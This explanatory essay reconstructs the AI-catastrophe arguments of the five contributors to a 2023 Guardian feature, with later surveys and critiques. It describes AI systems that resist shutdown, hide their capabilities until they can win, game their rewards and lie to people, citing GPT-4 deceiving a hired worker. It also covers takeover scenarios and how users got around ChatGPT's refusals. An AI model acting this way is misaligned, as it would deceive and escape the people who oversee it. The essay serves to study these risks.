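# The Guardian's "Five ways AI might destroy the world" (July 2023): the arguments of its five contributors

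## What was the feature, and who took part?

"Five ways AI might destroy the world" is a feature that the Guardian, a British newspaper, published on 7 July 2023. Five people who build artificial intelligence, study it or work on AI policy told the journalist Steve Rose how AI could lead to catastrophe. They were Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI; Brittany Smith, a specialist in AI policy and human rights; Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of highly intelligent machines since the early 2000s; Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at a grant-making organisation; and Yoshua Bengio, a scientist who helped develop the machine-learning methods on which current AI is based.

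The contributors worry about different things. Tegmark and Yudkowsky write mainly about machines that outthink people, and Yudkowsky has described a scenario in which everyone dies at almost the same moment. Cotra worries that people could become unable to check AI systems or do without them. Bengio writes about people who misuse powerful AI and about systems that escape human control. Smith's background is in work on the harm AI does to people now, and some in that field think talk of extinction distracts from that harm.

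The article was the second of a pair. A day earlier the Guardian had run *Five ways AI could improve the world* (Rose, 2023), also based on interviews by Rose. Its library catalogue entry lists the hopes as new drugs, an end to dull jobs, and long and healthy lives, and says the second article will follow on Friday. Because Rose collected best cases for one article and worst cases for the other, the warnings describe how a disaster could happen, but not necessarily how likely it is. The newsletter AI Authority made the worst-case article its top story, and recommended it on the grounds that people hear a lot about AI doom but seldom hear anyone spell out the steps.

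The newsletter calls the interviewees several AI experts, and the catalogue entry mentions the feature without naming them, so there is no independent confirmation of the five names.

The sections below take the five contributors' arguments from their own essays, papers and longer interviews, not from the Guardian's text. These sources probably give the arguments more fully, since a newspaper interview leaves little room for premises and qualifications. But they don't show which examples the contributors gave Rose, what Rose asked, how much an editor cut, or how firmly anyone spoke. An essay from 2022 or 2024 also may not match what its author thought in July 2023. Anyone who wants to quote the feature will need the Guardian's text.

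### The months before

The AI company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Mannie (2023), writing in June for the Canadian outlet Global News, reported that it had 100 million monthly users after two months. Mannie also wrote that a year earlier most people had never heard of a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word and can then write, answer questions and produce code. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Two public appeals followed within about ten weeks, and most of the argument over AI risk that summer referred to one or the other.

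The earlier appeal was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark leads. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key actors, and governments should impose it if the laboratories would not agree to one quickly. In the meantime, the laboratories and outside experts should write shared safety rules, checked by independent auditors, so that any system following them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, legal liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research. It did not ask for a halt to AI research in general. It listed human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics,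 and gain-of-function research, which gives an organism such as a virus new or stronger properties, as precedents for holding back a technology.

To make its case, the letter asked whether machines should flood the news with propaganda, whether they should take over all jobs, and whether people should build minds that might replace them. It cited papers on the social harms of language models as well as books on superintelligence. Some people who worked on those social harms were not persuaded. According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), the reaction to the letter exposed a budding conflict, based on identity as much as on argument, between people most concerned with AI's existing effects and people most concerned with its future ones.

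More than 31,000 people signed. The Decoder, a German site for AI news, named the businessman Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models. Marcus's signature shows that a person could want a pause without thinking that language models were close to outsmarting people. No leading laboratory announced the pause. The institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has some 134,000 signatures, goes further and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

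On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published the second appeal, a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement made news because of who signed it. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named among the signatories the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, then the leading AI laboratories, and three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) counted more than 350 signatories and noted that Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, did not sign.

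Unlike the pause letter, the statement contained no call for a particular measure, so signing it committed nobody to much. The head of a laboratory could agree that preventing extinction deserved a high place among the world's priorities and still go on training larger models. According to the statement's short preamble, reported in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the purpose was to open up discussion of the most severe risks, which people found hard to raise in public. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on an online forum the same day, the organisers hoped to make the subject one that people could discuss without seeming eccentric. The statement is good evidence that many informed people took the danger seriously by mid-2023, but not that they agreed on how it would arise, which was the question the Guardian put to its five contributors.

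On 5 July, two days before the feature appeared, ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, announced a "Superalignment" team to work out how to keep AI far more intelligent than humans acting as people intend. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN 14* reported that OpenAI gave the team a fifth of its computing power and four years to solve the main technical problems. It also reported that the company thought such AI could arrive within the decade and could cause human extinction, a warning similar to the Guardian's headline.

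### The five contributors

Tegmark is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the author of *Life 3.0* (2017), a popular book on the long-term future of AI that the pause letter cites. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), Tegmark, Russell and the physicist Stephen Hawking had already argued in 2014 that the short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, and the long-term effects on "whether it can be controlled at all". By July 2023 Tegmark was speaking both as a scientist and as the head of a campaign promoting a policy.

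Bengio founded and directed Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and co-wrote the standard textbook on deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple computing units on large amounts of data. The Center for AI Safety counted Bengio and Hinton as the two most cited computer scientists in the world. Bengio signed both appeals; Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* dates the first signature to 29 March 2023. Support from someone of his standing made it harder to attribute the worry to ignorance of the technology, though LeCun, with equal credentials, rejected it.

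Of the five contributors, Yudkowsky had worked on AI risk the longest. *Should we fear AI?* (Phillips and Yudkowsky, 2023), a conversation printed in the Spectator magazine eight days after the feature, describes Yudkowsky as head of research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky co-founded the institute in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, treats Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the two main figures of the 2000s, when writers on AI risk turned from loose speculation to decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. They modelled an AI system as a rational agent, which has a goal and takes whichever action it estimates will best serve that goal. Much of Yudkowsky's case depends on this model, and many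 objections to the case concern it, because nobody in the 2000s knew whether real AI systems would behave like such agents.

Cotra joined Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, in 2016. In her *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session from early 2021, she described herself as a senior research analyst and pointed to a draft report from September 2020 on AI timelines, or when AI might become powerful enough to transform the world. Her Open Philanthropy profile also lists work on "threat models", detailed accounts of how advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, which is very nearly what Rose was asking for. In late March 2023, she said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity with a podcast, that her work had been almost entirely about AI for about three years. According to a later 80,000 Hours episode, she led the funder's grants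 for technical safety research in 2024.

Smith spent ten years at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and according to Data & Society's *Brittany Smith*, a staff profile, led work at DeepMind on AI policy, human rights and racial justice. She then became policy director of Data & Society, a research institute in New York that studies the power of technology in society. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Brittany Smith*, a profile from the University of Cambridge, adds a later post at AI2050, a philanthropic programme for research on beneficial AI. Her exact position in July 2023 is less clear. The Org's *Brittany Smith* lists an associate fellowship at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre, but gives no dates. Smith now heads UK policy and partnerships at OpenAI. She took that job after long work on AI and inequality, and the move is little evidence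 for or against the argument she drew from that work.

### Five terms

The contributors share a vocabulary that is easy to misread, partly because several of the words have looser everyday meanings.

**Artificial general intelligence** (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks that people can do. A chess program that plays better than any human does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter used people as its example of general intelligence, because the same person can learn to drive, do calculus and play the piano, though evolution prepared nobody for any of these.

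**Superintelligence**, in Bostrom's definition, which Brookings quotes, far exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The newsletter suggested that a superintelligence might be to humans as humans are to chimpanzees, and called this comparison conservative. Neither term implies that the machine is conscious or malicious. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that popular accounts tend to start with a machine that becomes conscious and turns on its makers, whereas technical research has long studied useful systems that cause harm nobody intended.

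An **existential risk** is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so the term covers some futures in which people survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists three such outcomes: extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a lasting loss of people's power to shape their own future. A plague that killed a tenth of the world's population would be among the worst events in history, but it would not meet the definition if the survivors could rebuild. The definition might, however, include a world in which everyone lived comfortably under machines that nobody could ever overrule.

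**Alignment** means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. In an example from Brookings, developers trained a program to play a racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming this would teach it to win. Instead, the program learned to collect more points by driving in circles, and never finished the race. That mistake was harmless and easy to see. In 2023 OpenAI usually addressed the problem with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. This works as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. The newsletter warned that a superintelligent system could mislead its raters and be rewarded for it. Training methods also can't settle whose intentions the system should follow when people want different things.

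An **instrumental goal** is something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. Most people want money for this reason. Brookings describes an early example from AI, in which researchers told GPT-4 to hire a person to solve an online test that screens out machines. The model told the worker that it had a vision impairment, a lie that nobody had asked for but that helped it complete the task. Bostrom's best-known thought experiment is a more extreme case, in which a superintelligent system has the sole goal of making paper clips. It takes metal and energy from other uses so that it can make more of them. People will then try to switch it off, and it has a reason to stop them because it can't make paper clips when it is off. It doesn't need to hate anyone or value its own existence for its own sake. Bengio, whom Brookings quotes, calls survival as a subgoal "the most dangerous scenario".

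## Why might a smarter AI kill everyone, and could it happen at once?

Tegmark and Yudkowsky both believe that a superintelligence could kill everyone without hating anyone. Tegmark focuses on why it would do things that kill people. Yudkowsky also describes how suddenly everyone could die and why nobody would get a second chance to prevent it.

### Extinction as a side effect

Tegmark (2023) argued in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, a Time essay published ten weeks before the Guardian feature, that superintelligence might quickly follow AGI, which several companies are trying to build. AGI could do AI research too, so it could design a better machine, which could then design a better one again. The mathematician I. J. Good called this loop an intelligence explosion. Tegmark expects each round to take weeks or hours instead of years once the work needs no people.

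Tegmark next argues that almost any open-ended goal would give a superintelligence the same two instrumental goals, to keep itself going and to gather resources, as in Bostrom's paper-clip example. If its goals differed from people's, people would be competing with something far more competent for the land, energy and materials they need, and they would die as a side effect of its work.

Altman, who runs OpenAI, once wrote much the same. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as thinking that a machine would more probably wipe people out through indifference, while pursuing some other goal, than through hostility.

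The argument is weaker when the goal isn't open-ended. A system that has to sort one list has little use for extra power once the list is in order. Yudkowsky puts less weight on this limit, because even a machine sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off before it has fetched it. His institute tried and failed to formally describe an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to get itself shut down. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked AI researchers about Russell's version of the argument in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Of the 1,322 who answered, 54% said it described a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 14% said the problem was unimportant or not real.

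Tegmark explains less about why an AI's goals would differ from people's. In *AGI Ruin*, a long list of arguments from 2022, Yudkowsky argues that training rewards a system for what it does, and that many different inner goals could produce the same rewarded behaviour. His evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet the people it produced want many other things, and invented contraception. He admits that this is a single case, but says it is the only known one in which such a process has produced general intelligence. One case is weak support for near-certainty, especially since natural selection had no engineers to examine the results and change the procedure.

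### Rhinos and people

Tegmark's example of death by side effect is the West African black rhino. People exterminated it because they were smarter and had other plans for its habitat and horns, not because they disliked it. The rhinos could not have foreseen this, since they had no concept of rifles or a horn market, and Tegmark thinks people would be equally unable to foresee what a superintelligence would do to them. He suggests it might remove oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding, but thinks a cause nobody has imagined is much more likely.

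This makes the argument hard to test, because a failure to find any plausible method doesn't count against it. The argument still has some merit, since a beginner can predict losing to a chess grandmaster without being able to predict the moves. But that prediction is based on many earlier games, and there is no record of contests between people and superintelligences.

The comparison is still used. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), a speaker repeated the rhino example, added lions, and urged listeners to think of superintelligence as a new robot species rather than a technology like the internet. Leonhard (2023) quotes a Noema essay that rejects the comparison, *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk*. The essay argues that appeals to smarter species wiping out less intelligent ones misunderstand natural selection, and concludes that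 AI acting alone can't cause extinction in any of the ways it has happened before. Even if that is right, it doesn't rule out extinction in a new way.

A contributor to the online discussion *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* uses human prehistory to argue the opposite. Perhaps a dozen human-like species have lived in the last several million years, and only one remains. But modern humans and Neanderthals overlapped for thousands of years and had children together, and researchers still argue about how much climate and small populations contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction. Their extinction suggests that a more capable species can displace a similar one, but it is poor evidence that this could happen suddenly.

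The rhino comparison also has limits. The West African black rhino was a subspecies, and other black rhinos survive, partly because some people worked hard to protect them. Rhinos also had no part in making humans, whereas developers choose how to train an AI system and can test it before they release it. Tegmark would probably accept all of this, but he argues that developers don't yet have a trustworthy plan for using that advantage, and that AI's power is growing faster than their knowledge of how to align it.

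### Dead within the same second

*AGI Ruin* contains the best-known statement of the sudden-death scenario. Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a sufficiently powerful AI would be at least as deadly as a scenario in which "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead" within the same second. He meant this as a minimum, because he thinks physics already allows it and a superintelligence might find a better method. His example is microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread unnoticed and act together at a set time.

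The timing follows from the model of AI as a rational agent. A system that understands its situation and has goals its developers would not accept can expect them to switch it off or retrain it if it resists while it is weak. If it behaves well, they will keep it running and perhaps give it more power. Good behaviour therefore serves its goals until it expects to win, and when it does act, it has a strong reason to leave nobody able to respond. Yudkowsky adds that such a system could hide how capable it is. A safe system and a dangerous one that is waiting would then produce the same test results.

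Yudkowsky therefore thinks the first serious attempt must succeed. Engineers usually learn from failure, so when a bridge falls down, they build the next one better. Developers can learn this way from weak AI systems, but not from one that has killed them. A safety method that worked on weak systems also has to keep working on a system with options the weak ones never had, including defeating its makers. He thinks researchers would solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He would accept a powerful AGI that did one crucial job, as long as it had a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

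The argument depends on how abruptly dangerous abilities appear. If capability grows in small steps, some system will probably misjudge its strength or lie badly, and people will catch it. Those failures would be the practice runs that Yudkowsky says nobody will get. He replies that training a weak system out of such behaviour would produce patches that break in a much more intelligent one, and that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches a system to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Early cases of deception are therefore evidence against the idea that there will be no warning, but they also support the idea that training produces goals nobody wanted.

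Yudkowsky has since put the case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. The book argues that its title is literally true of any superintelligence built with methods like today's. Clara Collier, who reviewed it for the magazine Asterisk, objected that the claim about having only one try depends on a sudden jump in ability, which the book doesn't properly argue for. The philosopher William MacAskill also thought that it neglected how much people could learn from systems a little weaker than the dangerous one. MIRI still regards extinction as the default outcome unless governments halt development. Tegmark has moved in the same direction, from defending a six-month pause in April 2023 to leading an institute that calls for a ban.

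### From "smarter" to "able to win"

Both men think that much greater intelligence gives an advantage in almost any conflict. But *AGI Ruin* allows that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at noughts and crosses, because the game is so simple that a careful player can always force a draw. Yudkowsky expects it to win in complicated settings that people understand poorly, such as human psychology, by means that would look like magic. He compares this to someone from the thirteenth century studying every part of an air conditioner's design and still not knowing why the air comes out cold.

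A plan to kill everyone would need things that thinking alone can't supply, such as materials, machinery and facts that nobody has yet measured. Yudkowsky replies that a greater mind needs less evidence. He says critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, until the AI system AlphaFold 2 largely did so. That example does count against the critics, but AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so it doesn't show what AI could do without such data.

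Tegmark points out that people became so powerful by inventing printing, universities, computers and companies, not by growing bigger brains. He means that AI could improve without getting larger. The same history suggests that much human power lies in institutions and equipment that took centuries to build. An AI would have to take over what already exists or build its own, which it could do much faster, and either might give people time to notice.

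### Who would keep the lights on?

In a direct reply to the line about everyone falling over dead, AI Impacts argued that both sides can lose a conflict, and that an AI that killed everyone would soon stop working too. Data centres run on electricity from a grid that people operate and repair, with parts that people make. The specialised chips that run AI last about five to seven years. Replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, in which each step depends on a few companies, and much of the skill is unwritten and known only to engineers who learned it on the job.

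The AI would not have to replace the whole economy on the first day. It would need enough power to keep some of its computers on, and robots that could maintain the power supply and one another. Before its chips wore out, it would have to learn to make new ones, which includes mining and refining the materials and running the factories. It could gain time by using a fraction of the chips left behind and saving the rest as spares. A reader complained in a comment beneath the post that the author never tried to solve the problem from the AI's side and so missed partial solutions. The reader agreed that an AI would need people for some time, and thought the interesting question was how long.

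The reply's better point is that an AI couldn't be confident of running a chip industry until it had done so, and people would notice an AI operating a chip factory much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. The AI could instead persuade or force the necessary experts to keep working, but there are many of them in many countries, and it would then not have killed everyone.

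There are two ways round this objection. People might hand over power stations and factories because automation is cheaper, and then the rehearsal would not need to be secret. Or the AI might have the kind of technology Yudkowsky describes, which would provide a new industry as well as a weapon. In his scenario, the AI at first relies on the internet and human help, then uses them to become independent of human infrastructure before it attacks. So the objection is strong against an AI that relies on today's industry. It is weak if a small, self-copying technology is possible and an AI could perfect it without years of visible trial and error, but nobody has shown that an AI could do so.

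The objection also assumes that the AI has long-term goals and so cares whether it survives. An AI without such goals would have less reason to seize the world's resources, but it might still destroy itself along with people. AI Impacts notes that some human murderers kill themselves as well as their victims.

### RAND's attempt to find a way

RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, asked whether an AI could kill everyone by means that people already understand. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in 2025. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. It then tried to refute this by considering nuclear war, disease and climate change. The team set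 aside whether an AI would want to kill everyone, and counted a disaster only if it left no survivors.

Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the team thought some people would probably survive the explosions, the radiation and the cold that followed. But the researchers judged engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, even though a plague that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to restore the species. The main obstacle to extinction by disease would be communities that cut themselves off. Ordinary global warming would leave some habitable places, perhaps near the poles, but secret mass production of much more powerful greenhouse gases might leave none.

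The team concluded that extinction would be very hard but not impossible to cause. Vermeer wrote that an AI would fail unless it had extinction as an objective, controlled the physical systems involved, got help from people while hiding its purpose, and kept going after society collapsed.

The first requirement conflicts with Tegmark's argument, in which no human or machine aims at extinction. RAND has a point, since an accident that killed nearly everyone would probably miss some remote groups, and killing them too would take deliberate effort. But a change to the whole planet would reach an Arctic village as surely as a city, and both RAND's greenhouse gases and Tegmark's guess about oxygen are changes of that kind.

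The study is less relevant to Yudkowsky's scenario, since it examined known dangers and he expects new ones. Its standard was also stricter than the usual definition of existential risk, which includes a permanent loss of control that people survive. In the discussion of *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, an online response, one participant argued that losing control is the decisive event, because an AI that already ruled could turn some people against others and take as long as it liked. If so, extinction would not have to be sudden or come as a surprise.

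No public system seemed close to this in 2026. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September, cites that year's International AI Safety Report, which found that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. Axios also notes recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, so the report's finding about current ability is little reason to relax.

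### How likely do AI researchers think it is?

Tegmark opens his essay by imagining an asteroid that half of all astronomers give at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and says that half of AI researchers think the same of AI. His source is AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which contacted about 4,271 researchers and received 738 responses (17%). In it, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome described as "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", an answer that could also have come from someone who feared a permanent worldwide dictatorship. The median was 5%, and a quarter of respondents put the chance at zero. These researchers were also guessing, while astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path.

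Smaller groups in the same survey answered narrower questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median estimate was 5% when the question covered any advance in AI, and 10% when it covered only a failure to control AI. The second outcome is one case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the mismatch shows how rough the estimates are.

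The 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 responses and a response rate of 15%, and it produced the same two medians. A new version of the question, limited to the next 100 years, also had a median of 5%. The averages were higher, between 14% and 19%, because a minority gave very high figures. In the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. They also reported that 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Grace and colleagues warn that experts in AI are not experts in forecasting, and their results support this. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but an even chance that machines could do every job only by 2116, though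 the two questions sound nearly the same.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that the survey was biased towards alarm, since worried people may be keener to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, answers that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. A worried minority is therefore unlikely to have produced the figure, but much of the evidence comes from people who had barely considered the question.

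A team at University College London instead asked researchers what worried them most about AI. More than 4,000 answered in their own words, and RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports the headline conclusion that existential threat was not their main worry. AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at 4%. The two results are compatible in any case, since a person can give extinction a 5% chance and worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

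Individual estimates of the risk cover almost the whole range from 0% to 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky at above 95%, Bengio at 20% and LeCun at below 0.01%. Since then, more people inside the leading companies have given high figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. It also reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave a figure of 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates are not directly comparable, because they cover different periods and conditions, and some people count a loss of control as doom while others count only extinction. Hinton, whose own range is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess.

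## How could people lose control through misuse or dependence?

Bengio and Cotra give people a much larger role in causing the disaster than Tegmark and Yudkowsky, who describe a superintelligence that kills people to achieve its own goals. Bengio worries that someone will build a destructive AI on purpose, or by accident while hurrying to beat a competitor. Cotra worries that people will hand over one decision after another to AI, each time for a sensible reason, until they can't take them back.

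### Two hypotheses and three claims

Bengio set out his argument in May 2023 in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, an essay on his website. He defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophic for a large fraction of humanity. This is a lower bar than extinction, and an AI could meet it even if there were isolated survivors, who made extinction so difficult in RAND's study.

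His first hypothesis is that a machine can have human-level intelligence, because the brain is a biological machine. Bengio thinks anyone who rejects this must believe either that intelligence needs a supernatural ingredient or that the brain's computations would not produce it in any other material. His argument depends only on a machine being able to do what intelligent people do, and such a machine could be dangerous even if it had no experiences.

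The second hypothesis is that a computer that could learn as well as a person would generally surpass people. It could copy itself onto many computers, pool what the copies learned, and read the whole internet. It could also use far more power. Bengio estimates that a human brain uses about 12 watts and a cluster of 10,000 AI chips uses about a million. He admits that evolution has given brains some learning tricks that AI systems still lack.

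From these he draws three claims:

1. Someone could build a superintelligent AI that pursues goals of its own, since developers already train weaker systems to pursue goals.
2. Such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals were certain to include the well-being of humanity and the biosphere.
3. Someone could therefore build a potentially rogue AI as soon as researchers knew how to build superintelligence.

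The second claim is nearly true by definition, because "potentially rogue" covers any autonomous system that could do the harm. All three claims are about what could happen, and Bengio acknowledges that they don't predict that anyone will build such a system. The rest of his essay is about who might build one and why.

### Someone who wants to kill

Bengio thinks the fastest way to a rogue AI is for a person to build one and tell it to destroy humanity, or some part of it. Hatred, conspiracy theories, religious cults and psychosis already lead some people to kill. Such people are rare, and hardly any have the means to kill millions. A nuclear weapon takes a lot of money and expertise to build and destroys one city or region, but such a person might only have to give an instruction to a superintelligent AI that understood ordinary language.

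A reliable method for building safe AI would not remove this danger, because everyone able to build a superintelligence would have to use it, and a person planning mass murder would have good reason not to. Bengio cites ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained to refuse racist and violent requests. Within months, users had found ways around the restrictions. If developers publish their models for anyone to download, users can simply write new standing instructions. Making AI obedient doesn't help either, because a murderer would find an obedient AI more useful than an unreliable one.

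The argument's weak point is its assumption that the means will become cheap. In a March 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra guessed that GPT-4 had cost about $100 million to train, which many technology companies could afford but a lone fanatic could not. Copying a finished model, however, costs very little. So this route depends less on how many people can train a superintelligence than on whether someone who has trained one publishes it or lets it be stolen.

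Bengio wanted a ban on giving autonomy to AI more powerful than GPT-4, with treaties like those on nuclear weapons, and he recommended building AI that understands the world but does not act in it. He also wanted less poverty and injustice and much better mental health care, so that fewer people would want to kill. He rejected an idea some writers have considered, a world dictatorship that permanently watches everyone, because he expects such a government to care mainly about keeping power.

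### An AI told to fix climate change

Bengio also describes how an AI could kill many people without anyone intending it. In his example, people ask an AI to fix climate change, and it designs a virus that kills much of the human population because people are the main obstacle to the goal and the instructions did not make clear enough what counted as harm.

The example is not very convincing if read literally, because an AI clever enough to design the virus would surely know that the people who asked for its help didn't want to die. But it could know this and still not act on it, just as people who understand that sex evolved because it leads to reproduction still use contraception. Bengio makes the point better by comparing AI to companies. Society wants companies to supply useful things without doing harm, but that is hard to write down as a rule, so it lets them pursue profit within the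 law. Some then pollute because the fine costs less than cleaning up, or lobby to change the law, even though their managers know what the public would prefer.

An AI could treat a high score in training the way such a company treats profit. The extreme case is called wireheading, after experiments in which an animal presses a lever to stimulate its own brain, stops eating and drinking, and eventually dies. Bengio fears that such an AI would do anything to keep its reward coming and would give little weight by comparison to rules against harming people.

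The racing program that drove in circles to collect points is a harmless example of how training can push a system towards whatever earns the score and away from what people want. It is not evidence for the other part of this worry, that a system could harm people to protect its reward.

### Who meant it?

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies scenarios of omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, according to who, if anyone, intended it. The killing can be unintentional, or the intent can come from a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals or the AI itself. A scenario that fits several categories goes in the first of them.

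Bengio's example of a murderer falls under the taxonomy's category for individuals. In the taxonomy's version, terrorists rehearse an attack in a detailed simulation of the world until they have removed every point at which it could fail. The climate example is harder to place because no person in it wants anyone to die. But the AI chooses killing as its method, so it counts as intentional omnicide by an AI. Bengio also imagines an AI that turns most of the planet into computers to do its task better, which might kill everyone without the AI intending any deaths. That omnicide would be unintentional. Bengio treats these two AI cases together because no person wanted the harm in either.

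Better alignment could stop an AI from responding to a request about the climate by creating a virus. It would do little to stop the terrorists, because their AI does what they intend. The useful measures against them are limits on who can get powerful models and dangerous materials.

The taxonomy classifies a disaster as intentional even if the killers wanted only some of the victims dead. In its scenario for states, governments program drone fleets to retaliate automatically against enemy violations. One small violation sets off a series of counterattacks, and leaders who try to stop it look weak. The war kills almost everyone, though no government wanted that.

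### Wouldn't the defenders have AI too?

A reader of a Center for AI Safety newsletter about Bengio's essay commented that the essay seemed to leave out a step. By the time anyone could build a rogue AI, the reader argued, people would have other AI systems of similar or nearly similar power, and the rogue AI would have to overcome those too. The reader had heard this objection more often than any other from sceptics who accept that AGI is likely.

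A reply in the same discussion argued that if AI learns to improve itself, the first rogue AI might appear before people have much better help than they had in 2023. It also argued that defenders need AI that is both powerful and safe, which may arrive later than AI that is only powerful because it is harder to build.

Bengio's argument meets the objection only if at least one of three things is true: attack is easier than defence, the rogue has a long lead, or the defenders can't trust their own AI. Whether attack is easier depends on the weapon. Once defenders find a flaw in a program, they can send a fix within days to most of the computers that run it. Against a new virus, they have to develop a vaccine, manufacture it and get it to billions of people while the disease spreads. So the argument is stronger for biological weapons than for computer attacks. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis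 threat model for AI*, sets aside the possibility that AI will help defence more than attack, to concentrate on the worst cases. That is a reasonable way to explore a danger, but it leaves open which side would win.

Cotra has written about the other two conditions on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She observes that the leading AI companies have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. If AI began to make AI research much faster, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in ability, and nobody else's AI would be an adequate defence against the leader's. The public might then have to rely on a company's AI for protection from that same AI. Even if no company pulled far ahead, different companies' systems could share the same faults, because developers train them in broadly similar ways. If the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries were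 both badly misaligned, Cotra thinks they might cooperate against both governments.

She accepts the principle behind the objection, since police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, and software developers already need AI to find and repair flaws fast enough. But she expects that people will also come to need AI to counter fraud, propaganda and assassination by drone, and eventually for national defence, so even a successful defence would leave them dependent on AI for their safety.

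### How two companies could lose control

In *What we're doing here*, the first post on the blog, Cotra describes a possible future in which AI makes all the most important decisions. People can delegate a decision and still control it. Airline passengers let a pilot fly the plane, for example, but the airline can replace the pilot. The danger begins when taking the decision back would be too damaging, or when nobody knows how to do it.

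Suppose two freight companies compete for the same contracts. Each uses AI to work out prices, and a manager at each company checks every bid before it goes out. Each company earns £10 million a year (the figures are invented). If one drops the checks, it can answer customers in a minute instead of a day, and it earns £14 million while its competitor earns £5 million. If both drop them, neither has an advantage, a few bad bids go out, and each earns £9 million. Dropping the checks therefore earns a company £14 million instead of £10 million if its competitor keeps them, and £9 million instead of £5 million if its competitor drops them too. So both companies drop them, and each earns £1 million less than if both had kept them.

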